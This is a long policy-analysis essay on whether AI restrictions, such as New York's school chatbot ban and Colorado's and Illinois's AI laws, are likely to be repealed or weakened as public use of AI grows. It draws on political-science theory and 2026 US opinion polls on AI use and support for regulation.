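# Do restrictions on AI last once people benefit from the technology?

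## What counts as a restriction, a felt benefit and a repeal

New York City's public schools blocked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, but by May their chancellor was ready to "embrace" it. In September 2026, the city changed its policy again and barred pupils through eighth grade from using generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) for a school year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

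Public bodies have made many rules like these since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Other school districts have blocked chatbots, several US states have imposed duties on companies that build or deploy AI, and towns have voted on whether to allow data centers. Officials often act because they fear a harm, before anyone has measured it well. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, acknowledged this in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026), where he promised to spend the year of the ban studying the technology's effects. Meanwhile, more people use AI each year, and many of them like what they get from it. A rule that hardly affected the public in 2023 may therefore deprive many voters of something they value in 2028, and it is not obvious what would happen to the rule then.

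For a forecaster, the question is how likely it is that a restriction in force today will be repealed or weakened by a legislature, a court, an agency or the voters within two, five or ten years if personal use of AI keeps rising. The question has to specify the period because the answer can depend on it. If a rule had a steady 10 percent risk of repeal each year, the chance of its being gone would be 19 percent after two years, 41 percent after five and 65 percent after ten, so it would probably last five years but not ten. The answer would not by itself show why a rule fell, because restrictions can fall while use is rising for reasons that have little to do with users, such as a company's lawsuit.

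### The terms

A *restriction* is a binding rule that bans, delays, limits or sets conditions on developing or using a technology, such as New York's 2023 block on ChatGPT. ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) reports that at least 37 US states have official AI guidance that schools can use as a blueprint, but this guidance doesn't count as a restriction because it isn't binding. We measure how long a restriction lasts from the date officials adopt it, even if its duties begin later, because opponents often have their best chance to defeat it between those dates.

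A *felt benefit* is a gain that a person notices in daily life and credits to the technology. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 30 percent of US adults said that chatbots help their productivity, and 5 percent said that chatbots hurt it. Since 49 percent of adults use chatbots, about three users in five feel this benefit. Only 8 percent of adults said chatbots help their happiness, while 36 percent said they make no difference to it. Some real benefits don't count as felt because people don't notice them or don't credit them to AI, and these give people no reason to object to a rule on AI. For example, a bank's fraud filter may save a month's wages for a customer who never learns that it exists, and a customer who gets a faster answer from an insurance clerk using AI may credit the clerk.

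*Repeal* means the removal of a restriction by law, vote or court, with nothing comparable in its place. An order by the official in charge counts as law here. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) gives the example of President Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, which had set guardrails on the federal government's own use of the technology.

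*Weakening* means that a restriction stays in force but lawmakers or courts narrow it, delay it or replace it with a lighter one. Colorado's legislature weakened the state's two-year-old AI act in May 2026.

*Pre-emption* happens when a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. Brookings also describes a proposal before Congress in May 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Pre-emption can end dozens of restrictions at once, including popular ones, and the people who live under them may have no vote on the matter except through their representatives in Congress.

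A *sunset clause* ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Colorado's new act gives a company that breaks it 60 days to fix the violation, if a fix is possible, before the attorney general can proceed. That grace period ends on January 1, 2030, which will make the act stricter. When a sunset clause covers a whole restriction, it has the opposite effect, because the restriction ends unless its defenders win renewal. New York's one-year ban on AI in the lower grades also has a set end date. If the ban lapses on schedule, it should be counted as an expiry rather than a repeal, because nobody had to win a vote or a court case to end it.

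### Why "kept or repealed" is too coarse

Colorado is the clearest example of this problem. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, which aimed to stop algorithms from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of its "complex compliance regime". Companies opposed the law, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In May the legislature passed a substitute, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

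The new act repeals and reenacts the old provisions with new requirements, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Commentators described the change differently, first in LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) and a week later in PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The details support both descriptions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by lawyers at a firm that advises companies on such laws, explains that the legislature dropped the heavy requirements, including risk-management programs and impact assessments, but gave consumers what the lawyers call enhanced rights to notice and explanation. By the definitions above this is a weakening, since the load on companies is much lighter. A record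 that allowed only "repealed" or "kept" would be misleading either way.

Restrictions are better sorted into six outcomes: kept, strengthened, weakened, replaced, repealed and restored. A restriction is "replaced" when a rule of different design but roughly equal burden takes its place. "Restored" is needed for New York, where the restriction had been repealed by the summer of 2023 but was in force again in the autumn of 2026, so a check at either date alone would miss part of its history. "Kept" is the easiest outcome to undercount, because journalists seldom write about laws that don't change.

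The finer scale also helps because counting only repeals will make restrictions look more durable than they are if legislatures often weaken rules but rarely repeal them.

### Five kinds of AI restriction

A felt benefit can lead people to oppose a rule only if they connect the rule with something they have lost. So it makes sense to sort AI restrictions by what an ordinary user would notice.

| Kind of restriction | Whom it binds | What an ordinary user would notice |
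|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Often a public body, such as a police force using software to match faces | Little, unless the use was helping or hurting that person |
| Limit on access | The user, or the user's school | A tool that no longer opens |
| Duties on companies that deploy AI | Employers, lenders, insurers | A notice, and a way to ask for a human decision |
| Safety duties on developers of the most advanced models | A small number of AI companies | Almost nothing, unless a new model comes out late |
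| Limit on training or computing power | AI companies and builders of data centers | Nothing at first, then perhaps slower improvement or higher prices |

Some proposals to ban a use never become restrictions. In 2026, Colorado's legislature considered three bills to keep state law enforcement agencies away from data that could identify people. One would have prohibited government bodies from searching automated license plate reader records to find out where a car had been. Legislators postponed all three indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A repeal rate excludes bills like these because it counts only adopted rules, which may well be the ones with the firmest support.

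The clearest current limits on access are in schools. New York's ban covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the system, with exceptions for pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and some career programs. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, are banned in every grade. On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium for its estimated 378,000 students. Both are in force for the 2026–27 school year. A pupil who loses a chatbot in class may still have it on a phone at home, which makes the loss less severe.

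Colorado's new act is the leading example of duties on deployers. From January 1, 2027, a company that lets software materially influence a decision about someone's job, loan, housing or insurance must tell that person so. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to explain the software's part in it, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider. The act's status is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the detailed rules on October 26, and that enforcement was on hold because of xAI's suit. But the act mostly gives users additional rights, and loan applicants seem unlikely to campaign against their own right to an explanation.

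Illinois has the newest safety duties on developers. NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed an act in July 2026 requiring large AI developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), so the act will have been law for well over a year before its most demanding part applies.

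Current disputes over computing power are local. Voters sided against data centers in nearly every ballot measure about them in November 2026, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. These measures are an imperfect example of a restriction on computing power, because a town that rejects a data center affects where computing power goes, and perhaps how fast it grows, but does not cap the training of a model.

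### How many people use AI

Pew found that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in the summer of 2024, and that 24 percent used them daily. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65 percent had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the week before their May survey, up from 52 percent in early 2025. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool by July, up from 50 percent in November 2024.

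These levels are not very consistent. Pew asked whether people ever use chatbots, while Rainie and Anderson asked about a single week, yet Pew's figure was 16 points lower. Three months of growth can hardly explain that gap. The figures for frequent use are further apart. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, found that only 8 percent used AI at least six days a week in March, a month after Pew had found 24 percent using chatbots daily. Wording and recruitment must account for much of the disagreement. The Rutgers sample, for example, came from an online panel that was not randomly drawn from the population.

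The evidence that AI use is growing is much stronger than the evidence for any particular level of use. All four series rise, and Edelman's had reached 19 percent by August. A fair reading is that between half and three-quarters of American adults used AI by mid-2026, and that roughly a fifth to a quarter used it on most days. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone claimed more than a billion active users worldwide in July.

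### Two expectations

On one view, restrictions weaken as more people use the technology. When officials adopt a precautionary rule, the harm is easy to picture and the benefit is hypothetical. A few years later, many people have benefited, and if the harm hasn't occurred, they think about it less. They start to see the rule as an obstacle to something useful, and politicians notice. The first school bans fit this account. Los Angeles, Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland blocked ChatGPT around the same time as New York, and Mills Rodrigo writes that the bans did not last. Opinion also differs by use. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a split between heavy users and the general public. If most people become heavy users, public opinion might move toward the views heavy users hold now. But today's heavy users might have been enthusiasts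 before they started, in which case later users may not resemble them.

The rival expectation is that demand for rules grows with use. Brookings argued in 2025 that with cars, television and the internet, advocates advertised the benefits, problems accumulated as the technology spread, and the public called on government to step in. On this account, as AI use spreads, more people encounter an error, lose work or see a child rely on a chatbot. Recent polls offer some support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use was rising while views of AI worsened, and Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI. In Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026), 73.4 percent of adults used AI at least monthly and 62.2 percent opposed building more data centers, so at least 35.6 percent of adults,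 or nearly half of monthly users, did both. The weakness of this account is that people who want rules may not vote to keep one in force.

Both expectations could hold, for different rules. Someone who would be furious to lose a chatbot may be glad that auditors inspect the company behind it. The expectations conflict over rules that take a tool away from people, and New York's record on such rules fits poorly with a simple version of the first. The city's schools allowed ChatGPT again in 2023, when 18 percent of adults had used it by Pew's count, and banned it in the lower grades in 2026, when 44 percent were using it. But the pupils who lose the tool cannot vote, and parents and teachers had organized for the ban.

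## Why personal benefit might end a restriction, and why it might not

Many pupils in New York's lower grades have lost a tool they liked, and they can do little about it. Personal benefit can end a restriction only if someone turns it into political pressure, and several things must happen before that.

### From a useful tool to a repealed rule

The view that restrictions erode as use spreads relies on six steps, and any of them can fail.

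1. *People try the technology.* An effective restriction can prevent this, and nobody misses a product they have never used. But most AI restrictions leave people free to try a chatbot at home.
2. *They gain from it and credit the technology.* Only 30 percent of US adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, far fewer than use them. A gain may also make the technology seem safer, as some experiments on perceived risk suggest.
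3. *They notice that a rule costs them something.* A blocked website is obvious. A model that comes out three months late is not.
4. *They blame the rule.* If a company withdraws a feature in one state to avoid a legal duty there, users may blame the company, unless it tells them about the law.
5. *They act politically.* Most people who find a rule annoying never write to an official about it, and very few choose a candidate because of it.
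6. *Officials respond.* They may not if the angry users live elsewhere, if a better organized group wants the rule, or if the decision belongs to a court.

The share of people who might resist a rule shrinks at each step. Suppose that half of Pew's 30 percent noticed a rule's cost, half of those blamed the rule, and a tenth of those wrote to an official. Then only 0.75 percent of adults would write. The fractions after the 30 percent are invented, but they show how a technology can be very popular while a rule against it meets little resistance. But 0.75 percent of US adults is about two million people, and officials have given way to far fewer. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) reports that Virginia reversed course after hundreds of emails from Uber customers and efforts by a team of hired lobbyists.

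### Who pays and who gains

The fifth step is difficult because a small loss gives each person little reason to organize, even if millions share it. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson made this problem central to a theory of regulation. Wilson developed the theory in the last chapter of a 1980 book as an alternative to "capture" theory, which holds that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate (Contemporary Thinkers, *The Politics of Regulation*). *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) summarizes Wilson's scheme, which classifies a policy change by whether its costs and its benefits are concentrated on a few people or dispersed among many, giving four combinations. The standard examples below come from a teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. The placement of AI rules is an inference from Wilson's scheme.

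| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Standard example | AI restrictions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | Local limits on data centers |
| Concentrated | Dispersed | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | Safety duties on developers; duties on deployers; bans on police use; a cap on training, at first |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | Client politics | Rivers and harbors | None of the five in its usual form |
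| Dispersed | Dispersed | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | Limits on access, such as school bans |

Safety duties on developers are the clearest case of entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of companies pay for the audits while everyone shares any reduction in risk. Such a law usually needs a politician or campaigner to rouse the public, since each person has little at stake. That advocate may later turn to other issues, while the companies still have a reason to fight the law.

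Duties on deployers affect many more companies, but employers, lenders and insurers have trade associations. A ban on police use fits less clearly, because people whom the software is likely to misidentify would gain much more from it than others. Limits on computing power belong in two rows, because a data center's builder and its prospective neighbors both have a lot at stake, whereas a national cap on training would at first hurt a few companies to benefit the general public. No current type of AI restriction is mainly client politics, but a ban on AI legal advice would be if lawyers obtained it to protect their fees.

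The people who bear the burden of a rule can change as use of the technology grows. If safety duties began to delay tools that half the population relied on, some of the burden would shift from companies to users. By Wilson's reasoning, this would not necessarily endanger the rule, because people seldom organize when losses are spread among many and each person loses only a little. Anyone who expects personal benefit to end restrictions therefore has to explain how users would come to organize.

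### Platform power

A restriction might end because the company that provides the technology overcomes it on its users' behalf. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) uses the term *platform power* for the political influence a company has because many consumers rely on its service and would resent losing it.

Political scientists had long recognized two other sources of business influence. Companies can lobby and give money to campaigns, or officials can fear that companies will invest elsewhere and take jobs with them. Platform power resembles the fear of disinvestment in that officials anticipate trouble without anyone having to make a threat. But Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop promoting their services because of a new regulation. Officials worry instead that constituents will be angry about losing a convenience.

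A company needs a large market share to have platform power, but it also needs people to both depend on it and feel affection for it. People depend on their electricity company but do not love it, so they are glad when the state controls its prices. They may love Lego, but they can manage without it. Culpepper and Thelen argue that people both rely on and appreciate services such as Amazon, and that their phones connect them directly to the company.

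If this is right, much of the effect will be invisible, because politicians will avoid even discussing some rules, and those rules will never become bills that can be counted. The restrictions that legislatures do adopt will disproportionately be ones that threaten no popular service or that had unusually strong supporters. Even if most adopted rules lasted, that would therefore be weak evidence against platform power.

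The polling that Culpepper and Thelen cite shows that people liked these companies. Platform companies took five of the top six places in YouGov's 2018 ranking of global brands. In a Pew survey that year, 56 percent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even if it limited freedom of information, while 39 percent wanted the government to do so. But people who prefer that companies do the policing wouldn't necessarily vote against a politician who regulates those companies. Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that platform power was too recent to test systematically, and they illustrate it with cases.

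Those cases also suggest when it fails:

- *Users discover that their interests conflict with the company's.* In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that US and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms. The European Union was already drafting its privacy law, the GDPR, and public outrage contributed to a much stronger version.
- *People think as citizens rather than consumers.* Danish unions turned opinion against Uber by talking about tax evasion and the welfare state. There is some experimental support for the general idea: in Japan, prompting people to think of themselves as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9 percent.
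- *The users vote somewhere else.* Airbnb's guests are mostly visitors, while the residents who object to them elect the city council. The company has therefore taken its case to the European Commission, since Europe as a whole contains many more of its customers than Barcelona does.
- *Courts or independent regulators decide.* Facebook spent $45 million on a campaign for Free Basics, a free but limited internet service in India. The telecoms regulator complained of an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the company in 2016.

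National institutions matter too. In an interview with Good Authority, Thelen argued that platform power is especially strong in the United States, where unions are weak, responsibility for regulation is scattered and antitrust doctrine favors low prices.

The condition about citizens and consumers is hard to use in a forecast, because whenever a company loses, an observer can conclude afterwards that voters were thinking as citizens. It is more useful to look at where the users vote and who makes the decision, since a forecaster can check both beforehand.

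AI companies have some of this power. Many Americans already use chatbots every day, and a mayor who switched them all off would be taking a political risk. But several companies sell similar chatbots, so someone who loses one can use another. Keeping one company's latest model off the market would anger people less than removing every chatbot.

### Growing before the law catches up

Some companies enter a business with plans that rely heavily on getting the law changed, which Barry and Pollman call *regulatory entrepreneurship*. Such a company starts in a legal gray area, or breaks the law, and tries to become "too big to ban" before officials react. If they do react, it asks its users for help, as Uber did through its app.

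The method suits businesses that can add users cheaply, contact them often and tell which official represents each of them. Affluent customers also help, because US policy is more likely to change when high earners want the change. The method works less well against national laws, in front of judges with life tenure, or where executives could go to prison. Napster, which let people share music files, had a large and growing user base when it lost in federal court.

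A company's success in fighting restrictions depends heavily on which users it can mobilize, as Airbnb's record shows. In 2015 San Francisco voted on Proposition F, which would have tightened limits on short-term rentals. Airbnb ran an $8.4 million campaign in which more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on over 285,000 doors, and voters rejected the measure by 10 points. The claim that Airbnb's customers vote in the wrong place fits its guests, but its hosts are customers too, and they live in the city. The victory did not settle the matter, since Culpepper and Thelen list San Francisco among the cities where Airbnb's growth provoked a backlash.

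AI companies can grow fast and reach their users, but they have a weaker argument that their products fall in a legal gray area. Uber could claim that the people who wrote taxi laws had never imagined a smartphone app, but no company can say that of a statute written about AI. Early rules therefore deprive companies of one of their best tactics. However, general chatbots already have so many users that a total ban would come too late to stop their growth.

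### Losing a tool and never having one

People generally mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, a tendency that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called *loss aversion*. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some participants a mug and asked what price they would accept for it. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, yet the typical owner wanted about $7 for the mug, while the typical chooser valued it at about $3. The economist John List later found a much smaller gap among experienced traders.

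Loss aversion is a better reason to expect trouble for late restrictions than for early ones, because an early restriction that works keeps people from feeling that the technology is theirs. A school that blocks a chatbot its pupils use every night takes something from them, whereas a safety review that delays a model nobody has tried only makes people forgo a gain, and they may not know what the gain would have been.

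Early restrictions become vulnerable if people get the technology anyway. A worker who uses an AI assistant at home knows what they lose under their employer's ban, and residents of a city that bans a service know what they are missing if it is available in the next city.

Loss aversion can also protect a restriction. Once loan applicants are used to getting an explanation when a software assessment counts against them, a legislature that repeals the duty to explain takes something away from them.

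### Rules that acquire defenders

Once in force, a law can change who supports or opposes it. Political scientists call this *policy feedback*. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) gives the example of pensions for veterans of the American Civil War. After legislators made the pensions more generous, veterans organized to demand further improvements. A policy can also give a group resources. Gaps in public health coverage allowed AARP, the American lobby for older people, to sell insurance to its members, which gave people a private reason to join and made the lobby larger.

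Feedback can also work against a law. In the early 1970s, Congress passed regulations that covered many industries at once. Executives who had worried only about their own industry saw that they shared interests, and they formed or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable. Pierson warned that nobody knew how common feedback was and that the evidence for it was illustrative.

Most AI restrictions give supporters less than a pension does. Their main benefit is preventing harm, and people rarely organize to defend that. The most likely defenders are people who earn a living from the rule or have already paid to comply with it. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) emphasizes such investments. Airline deregulation lasted in the United States partly because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it, whereas Congress gradually restored tax breaks after the 1986 tax reform. By this reasoning,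 the Illinois safety act will be more vulnerable before auditors start to earn money from it in 2028 than afterwards.

Any restriction is also hard to remove once it is law. Barry and Pollman cite research finding a strong bias toward the status quo in US policy, which makes it difficult to repeal laws as well as pass them.

### Liking the product and wanting the rule

Another reason people may not oppose restrictions on a product they like and benefit from is that they distrust its maker. In early 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. In a poll soon afterwards, 56 percent of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, followed by Google with 5 percent. California then passed a sweeping privacy law within a week of drafting it. Yet the Blavatnik School of Government observed that Facebook remained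 financially successful, even after a $5 billion federal fine. A forecaster who looked only at usage figures would have had no warning of the new law.

It is less clear how long such distrust lasts. Culpepper and Thelen think consumers have short memories, and they cite research in which people who say they value privacy give it up for slightly lower prices. But a law passed during a brief period of anger can remain after the anger fades, because its opponents have to win a vote to repeal it.

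Wide use can also create harms that a few users could not. Thousands of apartments rented to tourists might affect a city's housing, though one makes little difference. Airbnb's growth in New York brought hotel unions and hotel owners into a coalition with tenants and housing advocates. Something similar could happen with AI in schools. A teacher can deal with one essay written by a chatbot, but if most of a class submits them, homework no longer shows what pupils know. Those harmed may include people who value the tool for their own use.

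Finally, many restrictions, such as audits of AI developers, don't make the technology less convenient to use. Culpepper and Thelen see no theoretical reason for consumers to oppose such restrictions. But users who don't notice a rule may not notice its repeal either, so the companies that pay to comply with it could still get it repealed. Businesses usually do best in disputes that get little public attention, where expertise and access matter more than public opinion.

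### Collingridge's dilemma

The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that officials could control a technology early on but would know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But, he wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) separates the argument's assumptions about timing, knowledge and the power to act, and questions whether they still hold. Platform power is one reason the power to act might decline, because the technology has millions of defenders by the time officials understand the harm.

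A precautionary rule avoids the difficulty of controlling a technology late, but it has to be based on early evidence. If the harm never appears, opponents will say the rule was unnecessary and supporters will say it worked. Both may be sincere, since the evidence fits either explanation. If the harm does appear, a rule already in force is especially valuable, because passing a new one by then would be much harder.

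Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can correct. For a legislature, that could mean a review date or a sunset clause. Either makes a mistaken rule easier to fix but also gives opponents a regular chance to get rid of a sound one.

### Rival predictions

The two sets of mechanisms lead to different expectations about things that an observer can check.

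| What to check | If felt benefits bring restrictions down | If the opposing mechanisms are stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules fall | Mostly those that take away a tool people already use | Few fall because of users; rules that users never notice fall only when companies defeat them |
| When they fall | More often as personal use rises | Mostly before or soon after their duties begin, and less often with age |
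| Who leads the repeal | Users, or companies that mobilize them | Companies, through lobbying or lawsuits, with few users involved |
| Where they fall | Where the users can vote for the officials who decide | No clear link with where users vote |
| How opinion changes | People want fewer rules after they start using the technology | People keep using it and still want rules for its makers |
| What follows a scandal | Little lasting change while the service stays useful | Stricter rules, even if use keeps growing |

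The row on timing is the easiest to misread, because AI use has risen since ChatGPT appeared, so any repeal since then will seem to fit the first column. Better evidence would come from comparing two rules of similar age, in places with similar levels of AI use, where only one rule took away something voters already had. If felt benefits matter much, that rule should be repealed first, and users should be among the people who got it repealed.

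## Surveys: do people who use AI want fewer rules?

If using AI turns people against regulating it, heavy users should want less regulation than everyone else. The best evidence is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Respondents came from a panel recruited by random sampling, and 93 percent of the first group also answered the second survey.

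Both times, the center asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. It also asked how often people had used AI in the past month. Heavy users are those who answered "many times" or "almost every day", and light users are those who answered "once or twice" or "a few times". These are the summer results:

| Group | Share of adults | Too little | About right | Too much |
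|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 21% | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light users | 45% | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 34% | 63% | 29% | 6% |
| All adults | 100% | 68% | 22% | 8% |

Heavy users were somewhat less likely to want more regulation, but they were also the least likely to think the government had gone too far. The spring results were similar, with 5 percent of heavy users and 14 percent of non-users answering "too much". So the main difference is that heavy users are more satisfied with the current level of regulation. This is somewhat encouraging for people who defend existing rules, but less so for anyone who wants a strict new law, since a person who thinks today's rules are about right may well object to tighter ones.

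The differences are also small. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the gap between non-users and heavy users is roughly nine points, so chance could produce the eight-point gap in the table. Heavy users were ten points below light users in spring and seven points below in summer, so a real difference is likely. The gap between parties is much larger. In the summer, 80 percent of Democrats answered "too little", compared with 58 percent of Republicans.

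### If everyone used AI heavily

The total of 68 percent is an average of the three groups, weighted by their size:

0.21 × 71 + 0.45 × 70 + 0.34 × 63 = 67.8

If every adult became a heavy user and answered as heavy users do today, the share who want more regulation would fall to 63 percent, or about 57 percent at the bottom of the margin of error for heavy users. On these figures, the spread of AI would still leave a clear majority in favor of more regulation.

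The calculation assumes that heavy use causes the difference. If people who were already relaxed about regulation took up AI more eagerly, further growth in use would not change opinions, and the total would stay at 68 percent. The remaining non-users might also react badly to using AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 67 percent of people who did not use chatbots thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Sixty percent cited lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, and 54 percent cited worries about their personal information. If these people start using AI because an employer requires it, they may not come to share the views of those who chose it.

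The calculation also assumes that heavy users' views stay the same. Even if everyone became a heavy user, heavy users' support for regulation would have to fall by 13 points before most people no longer supported it.

### Liking AI and wanting it regulated

Use is much more strongly linked to people's views of AI itself. In the summer survey, 54 percent of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), this difference remained after analysts accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Once they accounted for use, having heard a lot about AI did not predict a more positive view of it.

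Non-users and heavy users differ by 25 points in how they expect AI to turn out, but by only eight points in whether they want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in the spring survey, even among those who expected AI's effect to be "very positive," 43 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Another 53 percent thought it had done about the right amount, so almost nobody in this group wanted less regulation.

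Other pollsters have found similar results. In a Johns Hopkins survey from spring 2026, 80 percent of skilled daily users were positive about AI, compared with 24 percent of people who had tried it only a few times. Both groups backed rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation in October and 12 percent wanted less. Among frequent users, 62 percent wanted more, as did 57 percent of people who said they love the technology. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, so it has an interest in finding issues on which voters want government to act. But its four-point gap between frequent users and Americans overall is close to what one would expect from the Annenberg figures.

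The pattern is similar across income groups in the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026. Among adults in households earning over $200,000, 7 percent had never used AI tools and 52 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. In households earning under $50,000, 38 percent had never used the tools and 26 percent expected more good than harm. Yet 75 percent of the richer group and 74 percent of the poorer group thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

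People who like using AI can still want more rules for it, and one likely reason is that they judge their own use separately from what others do with the technology. Heavy users in the Annenberg panel were as pessimistic as non-users about privacy and jobs. About 69 percent of every group expected a negative effect on privacy, and 57 to 59 percent expected one on jobs. Someone who uses a chatbot to help write a report can still worry that their employer will use AI to replace them, and the help they get may not weaken that reason for wanting regulation.

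### What the pollsters asked

These majorities come from substantially different questions. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens in the spring how much AI should be regulated, while Rutgers asked people to choose between two opposed positions.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little, too much or about the right amount | 68% too little, 8% too much |
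| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Government is doing enough, or not | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI should be much more regulated, somewhat more, and so on | 48% much more, 27% somewhat more |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More or less regulation | 66% more, 12% less |
| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | Strict regulation because of potential risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

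Quinnipiac's question doesn't include "too much regulation" as an answer, so people who hold that view have to answer "enough" or decline to answer. This may partly explain why its figure is among the highest. The Rutgers question is the only one in the table that mentions a downside of regulation, and it produced the smallest majority and the largest opposing minority.

The samples also differ, so the difference in results shouldn't be attributed to wording alone. Quinnipiac's interviewers called 1,397 randomly chosen landline and cell phone numbers. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 people through a market research company, which filled quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region from people willing to take online surveys. Still, the majority for strict regulation in the Rutgers poll is notable, because the question mentions innovation and because AI use had grown quickly since late 2024.

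People are even more supportive of specific duties that take nothing away from users. In the Rutgers poll, about three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed. Colorado's new act imposes this kind of duty on companies.

### Evidence that heavy users are different

The poll that Morning Consult conducted for the Washington AI Network in May 2026 fits worst with all this. Of its 1,501 respondents, 18 percent used AI several times a day. On nearly every question, this group's answers differed from those of the country as a whole by 20 to 40 percentage points. Asked whose judgment on AI regulation they trusted more, 44 percent of the group chose the head of an AI company and 34 percent chose their member of Congress. Among all adults, 26 percent chose the company head and 34 percent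 chose their member of Congress.

The share choosing Congress was the same among the heaviest users as among all adults, but fewer of the heaviest users were unsure (22 percent, compared with 40 percent of all adults). The difference therefore isn't clear evidence that heavy users reject regulation. People who trust an executive's judgment about regulation more than a politician's might still want regulation, and several heads of AI companies have called for some themselves.

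The same poll found that two-thirds of these heavy users supported a local AI data center. That is very hard to reconcile with Annenberg's summer survey, in which only 17 percent of heavy users did. Annenberg's heavy group is broader, but this can't explain the difference. Forty-seven percent of that group used AI almost every day. Even if all the group's data center supporters were near-daily users, only 36 percent of the near-daily users would have been in favor. The same calculation for the spring survey gives at most 45 percent.

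The sampling may matter more. Morning Consult ran its survey online and weighted the answers to resemble the population, whereas Annenberg drew its panel at random. People who volunteer for online surveys and use AI all day may be unusually fond of technology. Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of adults chose that answer. The Washington AI Network released Morning Consult's findings on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. That doesn't make Morning Consult's numbers wrong, but the Annenberg figures deserve more weight.

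Some academic studies also find that people who use or trust AI more are less willing to restrict it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI systems that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. People who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning such systems. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which draws on a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, found that people who trusted AI technology more were less supportive of slowing AI down or banning advanced forms of it.

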